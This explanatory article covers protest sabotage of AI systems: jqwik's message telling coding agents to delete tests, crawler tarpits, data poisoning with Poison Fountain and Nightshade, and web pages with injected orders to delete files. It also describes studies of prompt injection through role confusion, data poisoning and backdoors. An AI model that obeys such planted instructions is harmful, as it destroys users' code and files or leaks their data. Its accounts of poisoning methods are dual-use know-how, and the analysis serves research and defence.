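# Deliberate Sabotage of AI Systems as Grassroots Protest, and Its Effect on Agent Reliability

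## What AI sabotage as protest is and which parts of an AI system it reaches

On 25 May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, released a version that prints a message telling AI coding agents to delete the tests and code that use the library. He considers generative AI unethical, and *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that he called the message "openly communicated resistance". His release is an example of AI sabotage as protest, which means deliberately making an AI system less accurate, more costly or less usable to oppose it or the way its developers build it, and not for profit. Others with similar objections trap the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, alter images so that models learn the wrong thing from them, publish faulty text and code, or invent news stories for AI search tools to repeat.

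Some participants use the word "sabotage" themselves. Algorithmic Sabotage's web page *Sabot in the Age of AI* lists such tools under that heading. The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that feeds faulty material to AI crawlers, say in a statement that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

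### What the definition leaves out

Blocking AI crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) withholds data but damages nothing the AI developer already has, so it is not sabotage. A website owner can list in a file called robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages, though compliance is voluntary, or can pay a company such as Cloudflare to turn crawlers away. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit communities and the tools they discuss, reports that over a million Cloudflare customers were blocking AI crawlers by the middle of 2025. The study's category of "anti-AI actions" includes blocking, boycotts, legal action and software for spotting AI-written homework as well as sabotage, so its totals cannot be used as a count of saboteurs.

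Motive also distinguishes saboteurs from other people who manipulate AI systems. A saboteur is satisfied if the system fails or loses its users' trust. By contrast, a thief who hides text in a web page so that someone's AI agent hands over passwords needs the agent to work well, and a seller who plants text to get AI search tools to recommend a shop needs those tools to work well too. A government that publishes its own account of a war across the web, hoping that chatbots will repeat it, needs people to keep believing chatbots.

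Legal categories differ from the definition used here, and protest sabotage may itself be a crime. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) notes that American or British computer-misuse law could apply to people who poison AI data. Some cases are borderline, such as an artist who alters her own pictures so that a model cannot copy her style. She is arguably just protecting her work, but the tactic belongs with the others because it works by misleading the model.

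The technique alone is seldom enough to identify the motive. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for text meant to give orders to AI systems, and published the results in April 2026. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* lists pranks, helpful guidance for AI tools, attempts to manipulate search results, text meant to keep agents away, attempts at data theft, and destructive commands. Some pages carried orders to delete every file on the reader's computer, which a vandal, a joker or a protester could have written. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and reported that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and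 February 2026. Many of the initial hits were research papers and security articles that discuss such orders. The number of hidden orders on the web is therefore a poor measure of the number of protesters, and classing a case as protest depends mostly on what the people behind it have said.

### The path of a web page through an AI system

What a saboteur can achieve depends on where their material enters the AI system. For example, a saboteur might write a page explaining how to bleed a bicycle brake, with one step deliberately wrong.

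**Crawling.** A crawler requests a page and the site's server answers. The site's owner fully controls that answer, and can send a crawler something that human visitors never see. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the operator of a sabotage tool decides only what its address serves, while whoever builds the dataset decides what to crawl, extract, filter and admit. The owner can also tie up a crawler with a tarpit, which is software that answers with an endless set of generated, linked pages. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler through one on their own machine, only the crawler's own limit on requests stopped it. A tarpit has no further effect on the crawler's resources once the crawler leaves, but the stored copy of a page can last far longer. Common Crawl keeps its monthly crawls, so the wrong brake instructions may sit in the archive after the owner has corrected them.

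**Curation.** Raw crawls are mostly unusable, so developers run them through a curation pipeline, a series of filters that produces a training dataset. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules about its form and discards near-duplicates. Some also use a trained classifier to score quality. Outsiders can influence the result only through the content of the pages, because they have no access to the pipeline.

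Any single web page is unlikely to get through the filters applied to training data. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public text pipelines and ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl responses through them. One pipeline kept 15.3 percent, another 8.7 percent and the strictest 0.2 percent, partly because only 28 percent of the material was in English. But no filter checks whether content such as brake instructions is correct. The researchers also compared poisoned documents from three published attacks, all of which had changed the behaviour of real models, with their clean originals. The survival rates of the two versions were always within 6.4 percentage points of each other. AI companies do not publish their own filters, which may be stricter. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* stresses how much filtering and review a misleading paragraph must pass before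 it can affect a commercial model.

**Training.** A document that survives curation affects a model only if a developer trains the model on it. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model behaves worse or differently. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes targeted poisoning, which spoils a model's answers to particular questions, from backdoor poisoning, which plants a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which just 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

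That figure comes from documents that researchers designed to tie one behaviour to one rare trigger, so it doesn't show how many documents it would take to ruin a chatbot. Nothing in the rest of the data counteracts the link to a rare trigger, whereas the brake page has to outweigh every correct page about brakes. TechRadar sees more danger in specialised models for hospitals, banks or government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

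Sabotage through training data is the slowest to take effect, but its effects last the longest. Months or years can pass between a document's publication and any effect on a model. When Zhang and colleagues examined FineWeb, a large public training dataset, its crawls ran only to June 2025, so it could not include anything first published in 2026. Once a model has learned from a bad document, the effect can last as long as the model is in use, and it can return in the next model trained on the same dataset. According to NIST, erasing a document's influence exactly requires retraining the model, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state. Approximate methods take less computation but offer weaker guarantees.

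Many AI products also use **retrieval**, which means they fetch web pages or documents while answering and add the text to the model's input. This text bypasses the curation pipeline and can affect answers without the long wait for training. If someone asks an AI search tool how to bleed a brake and the tool fetches a page with an error, the error can appear in the answer within the same minute. The model itself is unchanged and would answer correctly if given a better page. The effect therefore ends when the page disappears, the search engine stops selecting it, or the operator steps in. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reportedly told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and the company then fixed the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

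**An agent's actions.** An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. At each step, the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. These results can contain text written by outsiders. A coding agent, for example, reads error messages, package descriptions and test output, and the jqwik message could reach an agent this way. An indirect prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool output that is intended to give orders to the model reading it.

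Such a message either affects the agent immediately or has no effect, and its influence on that agent ends with the task. The consequences may last longer, since a file the agent deleted is lost unless somebody has a copy. The message also remains on the page or in the software, so the next agent to read it receives the same instruction.

### Why a model can take text for an order

Conventional software usually keeps commands separate from the data they work on, but language models do not. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in language model applications to this lack of separation and likens it to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

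A language model's input is a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that can include the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and a fetched web page. Developers add tags that mark the source of each part. They also train the model to put the developer's rules above the user's requests and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

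Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of those tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The classifier's ratings depended on the style of the text and hardly changed with the tags. It rated the reasoning passages 85 percent likely to be reasoning with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

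An agent can thus treat an instruction on a web page as if it came from the user because the instruction sounds like something a user would write. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Not every planted sentence works. In a separate test by the same team, a standard injection on a web page succeeded 26 percent of the time against a small open-weight model from OpenAI and at most 2 percent of the time against each of the other models. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models with stronger ones. A model may ignore an injected order because it correctly identifies the text as tool output, or only because the order resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mainly on resemblance, which would explain why models with nearly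 perfect scores on standard tests still fail against people who keep trying new wordings. Google's findings on the public web are consistent with the low success rates. It judged the simple file-deleting commands unlikely to succeed and saw few signs of the advanced methods in recent research.

### Wasting resources and making outputs wrong

Security researchers classify attacks by what they damage, and nearly all protest sabotage falls into two of their categories. NIST defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system. An integrity attack makes the system perform badly at its intended job and produce what the attacker wants.

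Zhang and colleagues count crawler tarpits as attacks on availability and data-poisoning services as attacks on integrity, though both fit these categories a little loosely. A tarpit burdens the company that collects the data, but people using the finished chatbot may not notice. Poisoning can also become an attack on availability, since a model that gives enough wrong answers is useless, which is what some people publishing bad data say they want. A protester may be satisfied with any wrong output, whereas a thief needs a particular one. This makes the protester's goal easier to achieve, but success is harder to demonstrate because AI systems make plenty of mistakes without sabotage.

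The table places the main tactics at the stage where they chiefly act.

| Tactic | Stage | Aim | How long the effect lasts | Illustrating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler tarpits | Crawling | Availability: use up a crawler's time and bandwidth | Until the crawler leaves | Nepenthes and Iocaine |
| Image cloaking: small changes that people hardly notice | Training | Integrity: mislead a model that learns from the image | As long as the resulting model is in use | Glaze and Nightshade |
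| Wrong text and code served to crawlers | Training, after passing curation | Integrity: teach the model errors | As long as the resulting model is in use | Poison Fountain |
| Invented news stories | Retrieval | Integrity: put false statements into answers | Until the page or the search result changes | The DuckDuckGo rabies answer |
| Messages in open-source software | An agent's actions | Either: stop a coding agent or turn it against its task | One task, though lost files stay lost | jqwik |
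| Web pages that address AI agents | Retrieval and an agent's actions | Either: turn the agent away or misdirect it | One visit or task | Pages in Google's scan |

Assigning each tactic a main stage is a reasonable simplification. Zhang and colleagues sorted 3,312 Reddit posts about anti-AI actions into ten families. In eight of them, at least 83 percent of the posts fell at a single stage or, as with boycotts, at none. Some categories still overlap. Nightshade alters images, so the study files most posts about it under cloaking, although its purpose is to poison the model. An invented news story that fools a search tool can also be collected in a crawl and end up in a later model's training data.

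## The crawler mazes Nepenthes and Iocaine

In January 2025 a programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, an open-source crawler tarpit that shares its name with a genus of carnivorous pitcher plants. Stories about AI crawlers swamping websites prompted the release. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* recounts two of them: in a single day, OpenAI's training crawler hit a joke site of billions of linked pages more than 3 million times, and Anthropic's crawler hit the repair company iFixit's site more than a million times in a day. Aaron B has also attributed 30 million hits to Facebook's crawler, a self-reported figure.

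Server load was only part of the motive. Aaron B told 404 Media that Nepenthes was also a sort of artwork, made out of rage at an internet that exists to extract money. He said boycotts and votes no longer worked, so people had to "start causing real pain to those above". The Nepenthes website suggests two uses. Site owners can hide their real pages among so many fake addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or they can use their own bandwidth to waste an AI company's computing power. A notice in capitals warns that the code is deliberately malicious.

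Iocaine appeared the same month. Its developer, Gergely Nagy, known online as algernon, hosts his own websites and told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that aggressive crawlers can knock such sites offline. At first he sent the script of *Bee Movie* to any crawler whose declared name he recognised. This stopped working when crawlers began to hide or randomise their names, so he wrote a program to identify them. He named it after the undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride* because human visitors should never notice it.

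### What a crawler meets

A simple crawler keeps a queue of addresses. It fetches a page, adds the links it finds to the queue and moves on to the next address. To use Nepenthes, a site owner puts a link to the maze on the site. A crawler that follows the link receives a page of generated text with more links, all to pages that the software generates when a crawler requests them. Nepenthes also sends each page very slowly, so each one ties up one of the crawler's connections for longer than an ordinary page would.

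Iocaine needs no link because it works with the site's reverse proxy, a program that receives every request before the site does. Iocaine classifies each request separately. If the request seems to come from a person, the proxy delivers the real page. If it seems to come from a crawler, Iocaine returns a maze page, even when the crawler requested a genuine article. A crawler in Nepenthes may therefore have copied half the real site before it reached the maze, while a crawler that Iocaine recognises gets none of the real site. Iocaine can also mistake a person for a crawler and show them the maze, which Nagy says he considers a bug.

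Both tools write their pages with a Markov chain, a statistical method much simpler and cheaper than a language model. The program reads some source text and counts how often each word follows each other word. Those counts give the odds for the next word:

probability of *b* after *a* = (times *b* follows *a*) ÷ (times any word follows *a*)

If "the" occurs 100 times in the source and "table" follows it 5 times, the program will write "table" after "the" 5 percent of the time. It picks a starting word, chooses the next word using these probabilities, and repeats the process from the new word. Neighbouring words fit together because they appeared side by side in the source, but a sentence can end with no connection to how it began. On Nagy's demonstration site, whose sources include *1984*, *Brave New World* and *Bee Movie*, the podcast's host found text about a guard who "would suddenly appear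 from round the table". A language model also predicts the next word, but it uses all the earlier text in its input.

### From wasting crawlers' time to sparing the server

Nagy's descriptions of Iocaine changed as he developed it. In the documentation for version 1.1.0, he called it a tarpit modelled on Nepenthes, but with a "more aggressive intended usage scenario", and wrote that it only generated garbage and didn't try to slow crawlers down. By version 2.4.0, he was describing it as a defence mechanism that should greatly reduce the load from crawlers without burdening legitimate visitors. The documentation for version 3.5.1 adds that the tool should cost its operator next to nothing, and describes a scripting engine that lets owners decide how to treat each request. The call to make "AI poisoning the norm" appears in both the 1.1.0 and 3.5.1 documentation.

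The maze also came to be used for identifying crawlers. Its links contain a marker that appears nowhere on the real site. A visitor that looks like an ordinary browser but requests one of these links must have got it, directly or indirectly, from a crawler that had been in the maze. Iocaine can then send that visitor into the maze without knowing anything else about it.

Nagy told Open Source Security that when he tried refusing crawlers with random error messages instead, some came back in greater numbers and better disguised. They behaved a little better when he gave them pages that seemed to load normally. This is one developer's observation of his own traffic, but a large company, Cloudflare, came to a similar view. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking can alert a crawler's operator, who then changes approach.

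In March 2025, Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for its customers' sites, launched a commercial version of the maze called AI Labyrinth. The company was then receiving more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, just under 1 percent of all its requests. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that disregards the site owner's wishes, it adds links that human visitors cannot see. These lead to a series of pages that it has generated in advance with an open-source language model. Cloudflare assumes that no person would follow these links four deep, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot and uses the record to improve its detection system.

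Unlike the Markov mazes, AI Labyrinth is meant to contain only real scientific facts, though they are unrelated to the customer's site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. The pages may waste a crawler's time, but a model trained on them would learn nothing false. Cloudflare built the product to protect customers, not to oppose AI, so it is not protest sabotage, even though it affects crawlers in much the same way. It is also far easier to use than Iocaine, which requires site owners to control the server. Cloudflare customers, including those on the free plan, turn on a single setting. Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures on how much time or computing crawlers lose in the Labyrinth.

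### Whether AI crawlers ignore robots.txt

The evidence suggests that the largest AI companies' crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, although supporters of mazes often complain that AI crawlers ignore it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two small websites, one whose robots.txt file disallowed every crawler and one whose file disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven of them obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and the crawler that supplies Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and then disregarded it. ChatGPT's page fetcher visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open their pages.

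Many smaller services did much worse. The researchers asked each of the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store to fetch a page. They found 23 crawlers belonging to outside companies behind the apps that could do so. Twenty of these crawlers never requested robots.txt, and only one both fetched the file and obeyed it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found less consistent compliance. They logged visits to 36 websites at Duke University for 40 days and analysed 130 bots that declared their names. On one busy site they tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. AI assistants and data scrapers obeyed less often than the bots of search-optimisation firms but more often than search engine crawlers. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, though they may still have obeyed it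 by working from an older copy.

The crawlers that site owners complain about most are often in disguise. *AI web scrapers* (2025), written by a site owner, reports 641 different names in the site's logs one day and almost 18,000 the next. The owner concluded that many bots had read the robots.txt file, scrambled their names and carried on. Visits under the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers fell sharply. Nagy similarly reports that crawlers identifying themselves as OpenAI's or Anthropic's usually don't return in disguise, though he says they ignore requests to slow down.

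Load is a separate grievance, since a crawler can overwhelm a small site without breaking any rules. But the findings on compliance suggest that mazes can also trap crawlers that follow the rules. When Zhang and colleagues examined the Nepenthes developer's own site, its robots.txt file barred crawlers from the download directories but not from the maze, so a fully compliant crawler could enter it. Common Crawl's crawler, which obeyed the rules on both of Liu and colleagues' test sites, has collected hundreds of pages there.

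### How far crawlers go into a maze

Soon after Nepenthes came out, someone claiming to be the head of an AI company wrote on the forum Hacker News that such a trap is easy to avoid. Aaron B told 404 Media in response that several million lines of access logs showed otherwise, and that even Google's crawler had not avoided it. The logs are evidence that crawlers entered the trap, but they don't measure what the visits cost the companies. Aaron B conceded that the crawlers work on large parts of the internet at once, so a crawler stuck in one place can still be collecting elsewhere.

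Zhang and colleagues tested the mazes more systematically. They started with the tools that people discuss in 25 Reddit communities and traced the output of three of them, Nepenthes, Iocaine and Poison Fountain, toward training datasets. They asked whether crawlers can reach the output, whether Common Crawl has stored it, whether it gets through public curation pipelines and whether any of it is in a released dataset. They did not train a model on it.

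In the first step, the researchers ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site of real text, with the same page size and number of links per page. The ordinary site ran out of pages after 395 requests. Iocaine supplied 4.37 new addresses per request, and 5,053 were still waiting when the crawler reached its limit of 1,500 requests. The queue grows because each request uses up one address and adds more than four. A commercial crawler might leave much sooner, for instance if its operator sets a limit for each site.

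Real crawlers seem to differ greatly in this respect. Common Crawl made 511 captures of the Nepenthes maze in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, or about 85 per crawl. That is very few for a site with endless pages, although the maze's slow replies may have helped keep the number down.

Some AI companies' crawlers go much further. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes an endless website for a fictitious company, built to see what happens if nobody slows or blocks the bots. In five months, it answered a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses. OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million of the requests and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million, while Silvers attributed 248 million to the Chinese company Alibaba. The site answered within about ten milliseconds, which made it easier to crawl than Nepenthes, and Silvers was studying crawlers rather than protesting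 against them. Still, even if endless sites are easy to avoid, several of the richest companies in the field had not avoided this one in 2026.

They may not have needed to. Silvers published a log entry for a page of about 23 kilobytes. If that size was typical, GPTBot downloaded roughly 3.5 terabytes in five months, which would fit on one hard drive. OpenAI also loses any useful pages its crawler might have fetched in that time, and has to filter out the junk. These burdens are harder to estimate from outside, but nothing in the public record suggests they are large for a company of its size.

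Operators have adapted in other ways. Cloudflare notes that bots now look for simple traps such as hidden links, and expects to need to make its own links harder to spot. Nagy has seen operators switch from easily recognised crawlers to real browsers. He finds this encouraging because browsers cost more to run than simple crawlers, and because they often request addresses that simpler crawlers had collected in his maze.

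### What a maze costs its owner

A maze answers every request, so it uses its owner's computing resources as well as the crawler's. In an interview with Open Source Security, Nagy showed Iocaine handling about 260 requests a second, or more than 22 million a day, with roughly a quarter of a processor core on a cheap rented server with two shared cores. His record was 70 million requests in a day. He said the maze caught 99 percent of bots. According to the documentation, making a maze page takes about as much computation as sending a static file. Diverting crawlers to the maze could therefore save computation for a site whose real pages need a lot of it.

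The bargain can also fail. In the week before the interview, bots looking for images sent about 4,000 requests a second to a server that could answer only about 600. At one point 20,000 connections were waiting, and the site went offline for a few hours. All of these bots were requesting maze addresses, so the maze had supplied the links they used to overload the server. Nagy got the site back online by having his proxy disconnect any client that requested a maze address, rather than send it a page.

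This makes it difficult to interpret Nagy's best-known figure, a 94 percent fall in bot traffic after he deployed Iocaine. The figure is self-reported and covers only his own site, with no comparable site without a maze to check it against. His later logs show hundreds of crawler requests every second, which suggest that crawlers had not largely abandoned his server. Both can be true if the 94 percent refers to traffic reaching the real pages, or if an early drop did not last. Either way, a maze is more useful to an owner who wants to protect a database than to one whose internet connection is the bottleneck.

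Silvers's experiment gives an idea of the most computing and bandwidth a maze might use. Traffic peaked at around 1,500 requests and 1.5 gigabits a second, before compression, and at one stage Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server. A network operator had donated the computing and bandwidth, which few people with a personal website could count on.

Owners may also lose visitors from search engines. Google's search policies forbid hidden or misleading links, and a site that uses them can drop in the rankings or disappear from the results. Iocaine doesn't need such links, but it can't separate search from AI training when one crawler does both, as Liu and colleagues say Google's and Apple's main crawlers do. An owner who sends Googlebot into a maze to keep articles out of Google's models will also keep them out of Google Search. Google and Apple let owners refuse only the training through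 an entry in robots.txt, the file that maze builders tend to regard as useless. Cloudflare tries to avoid the problem by letting verified crawlers browse normally and telling search engines not to index the Labyrinth's pages.

### Maze pages in archives and training data

Protesters disagree about whether maze text ever reaches a model. Among 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of tarpits and poisoning tools, Zhang and colleagues found 11 in which users asserted that the output passes training-data filters and 16 in which users expected the filters to remove it.

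Some of the mazes' text reaches Common Crawl, an archive from which developers build training sets. Its 511 captures of the Nepenthes maze contain 495 distinct documents, and it holds 4,353 distinct documents from two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer. These mazes belong to the people who wrote the software, so the counts are weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary site owner installs it. The counts are also tiny compared with the archive's billions of pages.

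Most maze text then fails curation. Zhang and colleagues generated 4,000 pages with Nepenthes's original text generator and 2,000 with Iocaine. They ran these, along with the Nepenthes pages from Common Crawl, through their rebuilt versions of three public text pipelines. The table compares the share of pages that survived with the share for ordinary unfiltered web pages.

| Material | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM-baseline pipeline |
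|---|---|---|---|
| Generated Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Generated Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes pages from Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Between 0.0 and 6.7 percent of the generated pages survived filtering. Ordinary web pages, many of them not in English, also had low survival rates, and the strictest pipeline kept a larger share of Nepenthes pages than of ordinary ones. Survival depends on page format, so the figures for these two tools don't apply to every tarpit. Code from Poison Fountain survived at a much higher rate than the maze text, but it went through a separate pipeline for code.

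One page of the Nepenthes maze is in FineWeb, a public training dataset. Common Crawl captured 53 of the maze's pages early enough for FineWeb to include them. The researchers searched the FineWeb data from two of the four crawls involved, more than 443 million documents in all. Those two crawls had captured 36 of the maze pages, and the search found one. Its text includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence. The rebuilt pipeline's rate of 3.0 percent would predict almost exactly one page out of 36.

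Nagy expects much more from his maze. He told Open Source Security that, according to research he thought came from Anthropic, about 200 poisonous pages could "pretty much kill" a model, and asked what 30 million garbage requests a day would do. He seems to have had in mind the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor, but Markov pages share no trigger and don't train a model towards any particular behaviour. His comparison also counts every answered request as a page in a training set, and most never end up in one. Enough Markov text might still make a model worse, but one page among 443 million documents is far too little to test that.

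## The image cloaks Glaze and Nightshade

An image cloak is a set of small, barely noticeable changes to a picture. Unlike random maze text, it pushes a model trained on the picture towards a particular mistake. Ben Zhao's computer science laboratory at the University of Chicago developed the two best-known cloaking tools, Glaze and Nightshade, and gives both away. Glaze (2023) is meant to stop other people's models from imitating the artist who uses it. Nightshade (2024) is meant to damage any image model trained on the altered pictures.

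### How a model copies an artist

A text-to-image model draws pictures from written descriptions. It can often imitate a famous painter on request, because its training data includes many works labelled with the painter's name. To copy a less famous artist, someone has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and released it for anyone to use.

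Artists could prevent this by keeping their work offline, but most of them find customers by showing it online. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95 percent of the artists posted their work online, and 53 percent of those had already started posting less or taken work down, or expected to. Over half of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. Campaigners against AI art helped distribute the survey through artists' professional networks, so the results may overstate how worried artists in general were.

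### How Glaze alters a picture

Image models use a feature extractor to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent both what the picture shows and how it looks. Two pictures that seem identical to a person can have quite different features, and Glaze relies on this.

Suppose an artist wants to post a charcoal portrait. Glaze first chooses a style unlike hers, such as Van Gogh's, and has an image model redraw the portrait in that style. Nobody publishes the redrawn version, which serves only as a target. Glaze then searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to the target's. Both pictures show the same face in the same pose, so most of the difference between their features is a matter of style, and the search spends little of the permitted change on anything else. The published objective is:

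minimise over *δ*: distance( *F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*t*) ), subject to visible change(*δ*) < *p*

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* the change, *F* the feature extractor, *t* the target picture and *p* the limit on visible change. The team measures visible change with a formula meant to match human perception. A model fine-tuned on the cloaked portraits links the artist's name to a confused mixture of her style and Van Gogh's.

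A higher limit protects better but leaves visible marks. At the level the team adopted, more than 92 percent of the artists surveyed were willing to post the cloaked version of a picture instead of the original. About a third would have accepted plainly visible changes. Some said they already posted low-resolution copies or added watermarks, so a little more damage didn't bother them. The Glaze website warns that the changes show up most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so the tool suits cartoonists less well than oil painters.

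In the original evaluation, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the work of 195 historical artists and four living ones, who supplied unpublished pieces. They then showed artists some of the imitations beside genuine works and asked how well the protection had succeeded. For the main model, artists rated the protection successful under 5 percent of the time without Glaze and about 93 percent of the time with it. The rate was still 87 percent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, and it stayed above 85 percent when the team tried several ways of defeating Glaze.

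Under this test, an ugly imitation counted in Glaze's favour even if a viewer could still recognise the style. The paper also reported nearly the same success for long-dead painters as for living artists. That result looks too good, because the team's website now describes Glaze as "less or not effective" for styles that the underlying model already knows, such as Van Gogh's.

### From defence to attack

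Glaze works against fine-tuning, where a few cloaked pictures make up much of the training data. It does little to a large model that learns from hundreds of millions of images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade to affect those models too, and therefore everyone who uses them rather than a single forger.

Zhao presents the tool as a deterrent. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *Fighting back against AI piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, he described its purpose as giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright". The Week's *Nightshade* reports a comparison with hot sauce that someone puts in their lunch to stop colleagues from stealing it from the office fridge. The argument is that companies will pay for licences if training on pictures taken without permission becomes risky enough. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer when MIT Technology Review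 asked how they might respond.

Nightshade uses the same objective as Glaze, but its target image shows a different subject or style. To spoil the word "dog", it takes a real photograph of a dog with an accurate caption and shifts the image's features towards those of a cat. Anyone checking the pair will still see a dog described as a dog. A model trained on enough such pairs starts drawing cats when a user asks for dogs.

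Poisoning a model takes fewer images than the size of its training data suggests. In one widely used set of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1 percent of the captions mention dogs. Like the faulty page about bicycle brakes, a poisoned dog picture has to compete only with other material on its subject. It also has an advantage over the brake page, because altered pictures all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog photographs differ in breed, pose and background, so their effects partly cancel out.

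Shan and colleagues tested the attack on four models. For Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in a popular open series, they further trained the finished model on 100,000 web images plus the poisoned ones. Fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single prompt. With 100, an automatic classifier judged that 85 percent of the model's pictures failed to show what the prompt asked for, compared with under 8 percent for a clean model. Human raters recruited online also judged the attacks successful. The damage spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" also failed on "puppy" and "husky". When the team poisoned 250 concepts at once with 100 images each, the model's output got worse even for prompts they had not targeted, and the model scored below an image generator from 2017.

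These results come from a short update to an existing model. If dogs appear in 0.1 percent of captions, 100,000 images include roughly 100 dogs, so there were about as many poisoned pictures as clean ones. The attack on 250 concepts used 25,000 altered images, or one for every four clean ones. That is a tiny number compared with the data Stable Diffusion XL had already been trained on, but a large share of the new material. According to the paper, developers commonly update models this way, so the set-up is realistic.

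Poisoning a large model from the start of its training would take many more images. In a small model that the team trained from scratch, the number of altered images needed was about 2 percent of the number of clean images related to the concept, and rose in proportion to it. The larger models had seen an average of 986,000 such clean images for each concept. At the same rate, an attack on one concept would need nearly 20,000 altered images in the training set. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a much smaller model.

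### Downloads

Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. Glaze had passed 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release. In 2024, Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, put Glaze's downloads at 3.75 million. Paradowski (2025), in *Light in the darkness*, reported more than 8.8 million combined downloads of the two tools as of June 2025.

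Few other forms of AI sabotage have numbers like these, but it is hard to estimate from them how many people use the tools or how many pictures they have altered. One artist may download each new version, and another may try the program once and never post anything made with it. The totals may also miss artists who use WebGlaze, an invitation-only service that cloaks pictures on the team's rented servers for people without a suitable computer. The effect of poisoning depends on how many altered pictures are online and end up in a training set, which download counts don't measure.

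### The case against relying on cloaks

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough public test of Glaze, and was done by researchers outside the Glaze team. They also tested two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They acted as a forger with modest skills who has only cloaked pictures and uses ordinary image-processing tools, most of which predate the cloaks.

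The researchers fine-tuned a model on 18 cloaked works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and used it to make pictures of ten subjects in each style. They made the same pictures with a model fine-tuned on the uncloaked originals. Five online workers compared each pair and chose the better picture or the closer match in style. The workers should have chosen the picture learned from cloaked art about 50 percent of the time if the cloak had no effect, and near zero percent if it worked perfectly. With the most effective of the four methods, the median artist's figure was above 40 percent for all three tools, so only a little protection remained.

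Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody was trying to defeat it. Artists can't control which fine-tuning program a forger uses. When Hönig and colleagues used a common one instead of the one from the original evaluation, the workers preferred the imitation learned from cloaked art 30 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that the original results implied at most 10 percent.

The sample was small, at ten artists, and the results varied widely between them. The raters were online workers rather than artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' weaknesses. Professional artists might notice flaws that these workers missed, but an artist loses income when customers accept the imitation, and most customers are not professionals.

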